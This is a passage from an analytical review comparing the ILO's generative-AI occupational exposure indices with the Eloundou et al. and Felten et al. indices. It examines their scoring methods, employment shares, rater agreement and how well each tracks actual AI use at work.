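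Ledingham and colleagues also use "augmentation" for a different group of jobs, those with a high mean and a wide spread, which the ILO in 2023 called the "big unknown". They call the ILO's augmentation group, jobs with a low mean and a few highly exposed tasks, "Concentrated" and consider it suited to automating specific tasks. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who compares shares of "augmented" jobs across studies may be comparing different occupations.

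Another approach is to label each task directly, as Crosta and Baier (2026) did for tasks in 124 countries in *Global Automation Atlas*. They found that exposed tasks leaned towards substitution, meaning that technology replaces the labour in them. This need not contradict the ILO's 2023 conclusion that augmentation is the more common prospect for jobs. The ILO would classify a job as having augmentation potential even if software could completely replace the worker in three of its ten tasks, provided the other seven scored low enough.

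### From categories to shares of employment

The ILO combines the occupation list with labour force surveys to find out how many people work in each category. For the 2023 index, only 59 countries had suitable data at the four-digit level, eight of them low-income. The researchers calculated the share of jobs with automation or augmentation potential in each, then estimated the shares for the other countries step by step.

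Suppose 30 per cent of the jobs in a three-digit group have automation potential in low-income countries with detailed data. The researchers apply that share to the same group in low-income countries that report only three-digit data. They do the same with two-digit and one-digit groups, which brings the total to 141 countries, and then estimate the remaining 48. The 2025 study uses the same method.

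| Share of global employment | 2023 index | 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| Automation potential / gradient 4 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Augmentation potential | 13% | – |
| Gradients 1 to 3 | – | 20.5% |

Under the 2025 index, 24 per cent of workers are in exposed occupations. The share is 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. Gradient 4 covers a larger share of women's employment (4.7 per cent) than of men's (2.4 per cent), largely because more women do clerical work. In high-income countries, the shares are 9.6 per cent for women and 3.5 per cent for men.

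These figures count people in occupations, so the 24 per cent includes every taxi driver even though the average driving task scores low. *The Jagged Global Economy* avoids this by dropping the categories and averaging the 2025 scores across each country's workforce. Luxembourg, the most exposed of its 141 countries, averages 0.37 and Burundi, the least exposed, averages 0.14, a ratio of 2.6. The ILO's categories produce a ratio of about 3 between whole income groups, which would normally differ less than the two most extreme countries. Cut-offs seem to exaggerate the gap between rich and poor countries, because a modest difference in scores can decide whether an entire occupation counts.

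### The big unknown changed size

According to the 2025 study, exposure outside the top category has fallen. Gradients 1 to 3 cover 20.5 per cent of employment, whereas augmentation potential and the big unknown together covered 29.2 per cent in 2023. But the big unknown made up 16.2 percentage points of that 29.2 per cent, and its share was only 8.6 per cent in the original working paper of August 2023.

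The higher figure, equal to 553 million workers, appears in the journal version of the 2023 study, which the journal accepted in February 2025. Gmyrek and colleagues do not explain there why the "big unknown" group nearly doubled. The rules for automation and augmentation potential are the same in both versions, but they give no formula for the big unknown. They may have defined it more broadly the second time, though this is a guess.

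Whether exposure fell between the 2023 and 2025 indices depends on which figure is used. The three 2023 categories add up to 23.9 per cent of global employment with the 8.6 per cent figure, and 31.5 per cent with the 16.2 per cent figure. The 2025 total is 23.8 per cent. Anyone citing a decline should say which version of the 2023 results they mean.

### What the narrower spread does to the totals

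In 2023, σ levelled off at around 0.2 for occupations with means near 0.5. Task scores are more tightly grouped in the 2025 index, where σ is typically about 0.1 for such occupations.

An occupation needs some high-scoring tasks to bring μ + σ up to 0.5 and enter gradient 1 or 2, so a smaller σ makes entry harder. If the 84 occupations with minimal exposure in the 2025 list all had a σ of 0.15 and kept their present means, 47 would move into gradient 1 or 2, including lawyers, architects, restaurant managers and university teachers.

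At the top of the scale, a smaller σ has the opposite effect. With a σ of 0.15, 11 of the 13 occupations in gradient 4 would fail the test μ − σ ≥ 0.5, and the gap in the rules would put them in "Not Exposed". So the scheme gives sensible results for the most exposed occupations only because the task scores within each one are so close together. The narrower spread also helps explain why the top category grew from 2.3 to 3.3 per cent of employment while many clerical scores fell.

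The narrower spread adds workers at the top and removes them at the bottom. It probably lowers the exposed total, because 47 occupations would enter the exposed group and 11 would leave if σ were 0.15. The net effect depends on how many people work in each occupation. The ILO could settle the question by applying the 2025 rules to the 2023 scores and publishing the result.

### The same job title in poorer countries

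The employment estimates also assume that people with the same occupation code do the same tasks everywhere. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) tested this assumption in *Disruption without Dividend*, an ILO working paper written with World Bank researchers. They used PIAAC and STEP skills surveys from 46 countries, which ask workers what they do in their jobs. Workers in developing countries reported substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind of thinking work that generative AI affects most, even when their occupations were highly exposed on the ILO's list. Applying one task list to every country therefore overstates exposure in poorer ones.

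The estimates also depend on the data used. Using individual survey records from 50 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of employment in low-income countries was exposed, compared with 11 per cent in the ILO's global model. For high-income countries the two figures were close, at 32 and 34 per cent. Both low-income figures probably overstate what generative AI could do there, because they are based on the standard list of tasks.

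The working paper also looked at internet access. Even in low-income countries, workers in jobs open to automation usually have a good enough connection for the technology to displace them, while many of those who could gain from augmentation do not. The paper concludes that poorer countries may feel the disruption before the benefits. That conclusion depends on classifying gradients 1 and 2 as leaning towards augmentation. If partial automation mainly lets employers manage with fewer staff, poor internet access would be protecting some of these workers as well as holding them back.

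The survey results affect the spread as well as the mean. If an accountant in a poorer country mostly records transactions and seldom analyses them, some of the tasks used to calculate the occupation's μ and σ are not part of that accountant's job. Removing them could move the job up or down the gradients, depending on how the remaining tasks score. Lowering only a country's average exposure would not correct for this. Differences within one country can be just as large. In the Civil Service data of Ledingham and colleagues, profession and grade together explained only 4 per cent of the variation in task exposure, while differences between tasks in the same role explained 65 per cent.

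## Comparison with Eloundou et al. and Felten et al.

Much of the research on AI and jobs uses one of two American indices instead of the ILO's. Eloundou et al. rate tasks, as the ILO does, but by how much time a worker could save. Felten et al. rate human abilities, such as oral comprehension, rather than tasks.

### Eloundou et al.: halving the time for a task

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used two lists from O\*NET. One has 19,265 tasks, each tied to an occupation, and the other has 2,087 more general activities that can recur across occupations. For example, O\*NET files a casino cashier's task of cashing cheques and an online merchant's task of emailing order confirmations under the same activity, executing financial transactions.

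Raters labeled each item by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes while keeping quality equal. Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

| Label | Meaning | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model saves little or no time, or quality falls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | ChatGPT alone could halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
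| E2 | Only extra software built on the model could halve the time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

(Raters marked tasks that need image tools as E3, which the researchers then counted as E2.)

The last three columns show what each label adds to the study's three measures of exposure. An occupation's score on each measure is a weighted average over its tasks, and O\*NET's core tasks usually count twice as much as supplemental ones. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, its α is 0.2, its β is 0.4 and its ζ is 0.6.

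Eloundou et al. prefer β, which gives E2 half credit because someone must first invest in the extra software. The choice of half is a judgement, and it has a large effect. Mouchel and colleagues used these labels to count American workers in occupations that score above 0.5, and found 5.5 million with no credit for E2, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. The ILO's 2023 prompt did not mention extra software, so the amount of it assumed in the scores may vary from task to task.

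### How well GPT-4 matched the human raters

ILO papers cite Eloundou et al. as evidence that GPT-4 agrees with AI experts. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024), an ILO and World Bank paper on Latin America, refers to "a survey of 70 AI experts". Eloundou et al. instead say that they labelled many items themselves, including the clearly physical activities, and hired annotators who had reviewed the output of GPT models for OpenAI's alignment work.

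These raters knew what the models could produce but knew less about the jobs. The researchers acknowledge that the group was not occupationally diverse and that most raters did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. For its 2025 index, the ILO chose experts who knew more about labour markets than about AI.

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on whether a task was exposed (E1 or E2 against E0) for 82.1 per cent of tasks, with a correlation of 0.65. They agreed on whether ChatGPT alone was enough (E1 against the rest) for 80.8 per cent, but the correlation was only 0.22. The 80.8 per cent figure is misleading because the humans gave E1 to only about 15 per cent of tasks, so a rater who never used that label would have matched them about 85 per cent of the time. When all three labels were compared separately, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 65.6 per cent of tasks.

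The researchers had also adjusted the rubric they gave GPT-4 to bring GPT-4's answers closer to a set of human labels, so the test was not fully independent. When they tried a slightly different version, GPT-4 gave the same label on only 76 per cent of tasks. The study therefore supports using GPT-4 to separate exposed tasks from unexposed ones, but it gives much less support for fine distinctions, such as the ILO's distinction between scores of 0.6 and 0.8.

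ILO papers also tend to restate the American results as if they were about automation. According to *GPTs are GPTs*, about 80 per cent of US workers are in occupations where language models could affect at least 10 per cent of the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly did not separate helping workers from displacing them, but *Buffer or Bottleneck?* describes the affected tasks as "replaced". The ILO's research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) says the question was whether ChatGPT could perform a task in half the time, whereas raters judged whether a person with access to ChatGPT could.

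### Felten et al.: abilities instead of tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans developed their index, the AI Occupational Exposure score, in papers from 2018 and 2021. Their 2023 paper, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, explains the 2021 version and adapts it to language models.

O\*NET describes more than 800 occupations in terms of 52 abilities, from inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness. The researchers took ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, strategy games and language modelling, and had crowd workers rate how closely each one is related to each ability. They then calculated exposure in two steps:

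Aⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢⱼ

Exposureₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

In the first step, xᵢⱼ is the relatedness of application i to ability j, and wᵢ is the weight of that application. The sum, Aⱼ, is the ability's exposure. In the second step, Lⱼₖ and Iⱼₖ are O\*NET's ratings of how prevalent and how important the ability is in occupation k.

Suppose an occupation uses only two abilities. Written comprehension has an A of 0.8 and an L × I of 12, while arm-hand steadiness has an A of 0.1 and an L × I of 3. The occupation's exposure is (0.8 × 12 + 0.1 × 3) ÷ 15, or 0.66.

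The 2021 index gives all ten applications a weight of 1. The 2023 version keeps that weight for language modelling and sets the other nine to 0. Telemarketers replace genetic counsellors as the most exposed occupation, followed by university teachers of literature, languages, history and law.

The formula has no term for how well AI performs, so even if language models improved greatly, every occupation's score would stay the same until someone collected new ratings of relatedness.

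### One clerical task under the three methods

In the ILO's 2023 study, GPT-4 gave the task of verifying financial documents, such as payment records, an average automation score of 0.73.

Under the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, a rater would consider whether a clerk with ChatGPT could check the records in half the time without missing more errors. The answer might be no if the clerk had to paste each record into a chat window. The rater would then consider software that connects the model to the payment system, and would probably rate the task E2, which counts as 0 in α, 0.5 in β and 1 in ζ.

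Felten and colleagues would have crowd workers rate how closely language modelling is related to written comprehension and other abilities, without asking anyone about the task. They would then take the importance of those abilities in the clerk's occupation from O\*NET. A clerk who verifies payments and one who mostly greets visitors would get the same score if they were in the same O\*NET occupation.

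| | ILO | Eloundou and colleagues | Felten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | Task | Task or work activity | Human ability |
| Question | How far could generative AI automate it? | Could a language model, alone or with extra software, halve the time at equal quality? | How closely is an AI application related to it? |
| Rater | GPT-4 in 2023; models guided by worker and expert scores in 2025 | The researchers and hired annotators; GPT-4 separately | Crowd workers |
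| Source | ISCO-08, plus Polish tasks in 2025 | O\*NET tasks and activities | O\*NET abilities |
| Weights | Equal | Core tasks usually count double | Prevalence × importance |
| Automation and augmentation | Inferred from the mean and spread of task scores | Not separated | Not separated |

Human raters give the average occupation a β of 0.30, almost exactly the ILO's average in both of its indices, but the units differ, so the match does not mean the findings are similar. The ILO's figure is an average automation score, whereas a β of 0.30 could mean that ChatGPT can speed up 30 per cent of an occupation's tasks, or that extra software could speed up 60 per cent.

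*Nine Raters, One Index* combines the two American methods. It uses labels adapted from Eloundou and colleagues and, like Felten and colleagues, weights by importance, using ratings from British workers. It also lowers the required time saving from 50 to 25 per cent, which its authors admit is arbitrary too.

### Where the indices agree and differ

*The Jagged Global Economy* reports that the ILO's 2025 scores correlate highly with alternatives, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, across occupations and countries. Nurski and Ruer (2024), in *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*, applied the ILO's and Felten's indices to the European Labour Force Survey and found that women, younger workers and highly educated workers were more exposed on both.

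Gmyrek and colleagues plotted the ILO's 2023 scores against Felten's for their Latin American study and found them "quite aligned", except that Felten's index rates many more managers and professionals as highly exposed. They chose the ILO scores partly because they thought this difference made Felten's unrealistic for many developing countries. That reason is weak, since the ILO also applies the same scores to every country. A stronger reason they gave is that the ILO scores were made for ISCO-08 and so need no conversion from American occupations.

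They also object that Felten's scores cover a wider range of AI than generative AI. This is true of the 2021 index, but their chart uses the 2023 scores, which give weight only to language modelling. Those scores are narrower than generative AI in one respect, since they leave out image generation.

The objection still partly holds in practice. Felten and colleagues report a correlation of 0.979 between the two versions, so scores for language modelling and for AI in general rank occupations almost identically, despite some changes at the very top. The range of applications therefore cannot explain why so many managers and professionals score highly. A more likely reason is that the scores are based on abilities. Managers need comprehension and reasoning for most of what they do, and the formula counts these abilities as exposed even when a manager is using them to settle a dispute between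 two employees. Someone rating that task directly would probably give it a low score.

The indices also differ in how strongly they correlate with wages. The ILO brief reports correlations of 0.54 for Felten's index, 0.42 for Eloundou's and 0.28 for the ILO's 2023 index, all taken from a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). The ILO index's lower correlation fits its emphasis on clerks, who typically earn less than managers and professionals. Frey and Osborne's well-known index, which predates generative AI, had a correlation of −0.56, so in this respect the three newer indices are more like each other than some older work.

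Highly correlated exposure scores can still lead to different conclusions. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between a score of exposure to language models and Felten's index. On both measures, more exposed occupations had fewer dull, dirty or dangerous working conditions, but the association was about one and a half times as strong with Felten's index when occupations were weighted equally.

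Eloundou and colleagues themselves reported little association between their scores and Felten's 2018 index. This does not contradict the high correlation, because their regression also included several other measures of automation. The result mainly shows that Felten's index added little beyond those measures.

### Which scores track the use of AI

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) compared exposure scores with a US survey that asked workers whether they used generative AI at work. The survey ran in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Across 141 occupations, the share of workers using AI correlated at 0.73 with Eloundou's ζ and at 0.70 with Felten's 2023 scores. Each index therefore accounts for about half of the variation in use two or three years later.

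Dominski and colleagues also built a new index by having three recent models rate 99,157 subtasks. Its scores for AI agents correlated with use at only 0.57. The increase in an occupation's score since before generative AI correlated with use at 0.71, which was no better than the older indices. The increase from chatbots to reasoning models alone correlated at 0.77, but this was the highest of several comparisons and may be partly due to chance.

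The result for Felten's index is surprising because its formula doesn't measure what ChatGPT can do. Both older indices probably do well largely because people use AI more in jobs that involve a lot of reading, writing and analysis, and almost any measure of such work would reflect that.

Mouchel and colleagues compared Eloundou's scores and four versions of their own index with records of how people use Claude. Across 756 occupations, the correlation with use was 0.64 for Eloundou's scores and between 0.60 and 0.69 for the four versions. But the usage measure favours Eloundou's scores, because it counts a task as used only if Eloundou and colleagues' labels mark it as exposed.

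To get round this, the researchers looked only at tasks that passed that filter. They paired tasks that people used Claude for with tasks that they did not, and checked how often the used task had the higher score. Eloundou's scores were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the new versions were right 64 to 67 per cent of the time. Among these tasks, the older scores differ only in whether the label is E1 or E2. That distinction seems only weakly related to actual use, and GPT-4's ratings also correlated poorly with the human raters' on it.

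Neither of these comparisons included the ILO's scores. *The Jagged Global Economy* checks those scores against Microsoft's data on AI adoption by country, but that is an easier test because rich countries tend to have both more office jobs and better internet access.

The ILO's index might track actual use of generative AI less closely than the American indices do. In the survey used by Dominski and colleagues, 81 per cent of computer programmers used generative AI, compared with 44 per cent of a mixed group of office and administrative workers, but the ILO gives its highest scores to clerks. This would not necessarily be a fault, because the ILO asked how far software could do a task without a person, and a survey of workers cannot record tasks that workers no longer do.

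### What the older scores miss

Scores from 2023 may still rank occupations well, but they are now too low. On the 100-point scale of Dominski and colleagues, average exposure rises from 27 for chatbots to 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents. The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rises from 8 per cent for chatbots to 41 per cent for agents. These figures are rough because they come from language models rating descriptions of each stage, and their estimates of how much agents add varied. But they suggest that the ILO's 2025 scores, which predate the wide use of reasoning models at work, understate what current systems can do.

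Scores based on US occupations are also hard to apply in other countries. The review *AI Exposure Scores* gives the example of a Danish study that could include only occupations with a clear match between the US and international classifications. *AI Exposure Scores* also notes that newer models differ most on supervisors and on jobs that mix mental and physical work, which depend heavily on judgement and personal contact that a list of separate tasks leaves out. The ILO's index avoids the problem of matching classifications, but it still leaves out this judgement and personal contact.

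The review also describes research by Frank and colleagues, who combined five established measures, including Felten's and Eloundou's, to predict the risk of unemployment. The combination explained 29.8 per cent of the variation between occupations, and none of the measures did well alone. The measures the review names do not include the ILO's.

Updating exposure scores can change the scores of individual occupations substantially, even when the overall ranking changes little. Mouchel and colleagues' main index has a rank correlation of 0.91 with Eloundou et al.'s scores, yet paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. AI did not get worse at transcribing speech between 2023 and 2026, so the fall for court reporters must come from the method. It is unclear how much of the rise for paralegals reflects better AI, because the models and the method changed together,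 as they did in the ILO's 2025 update.
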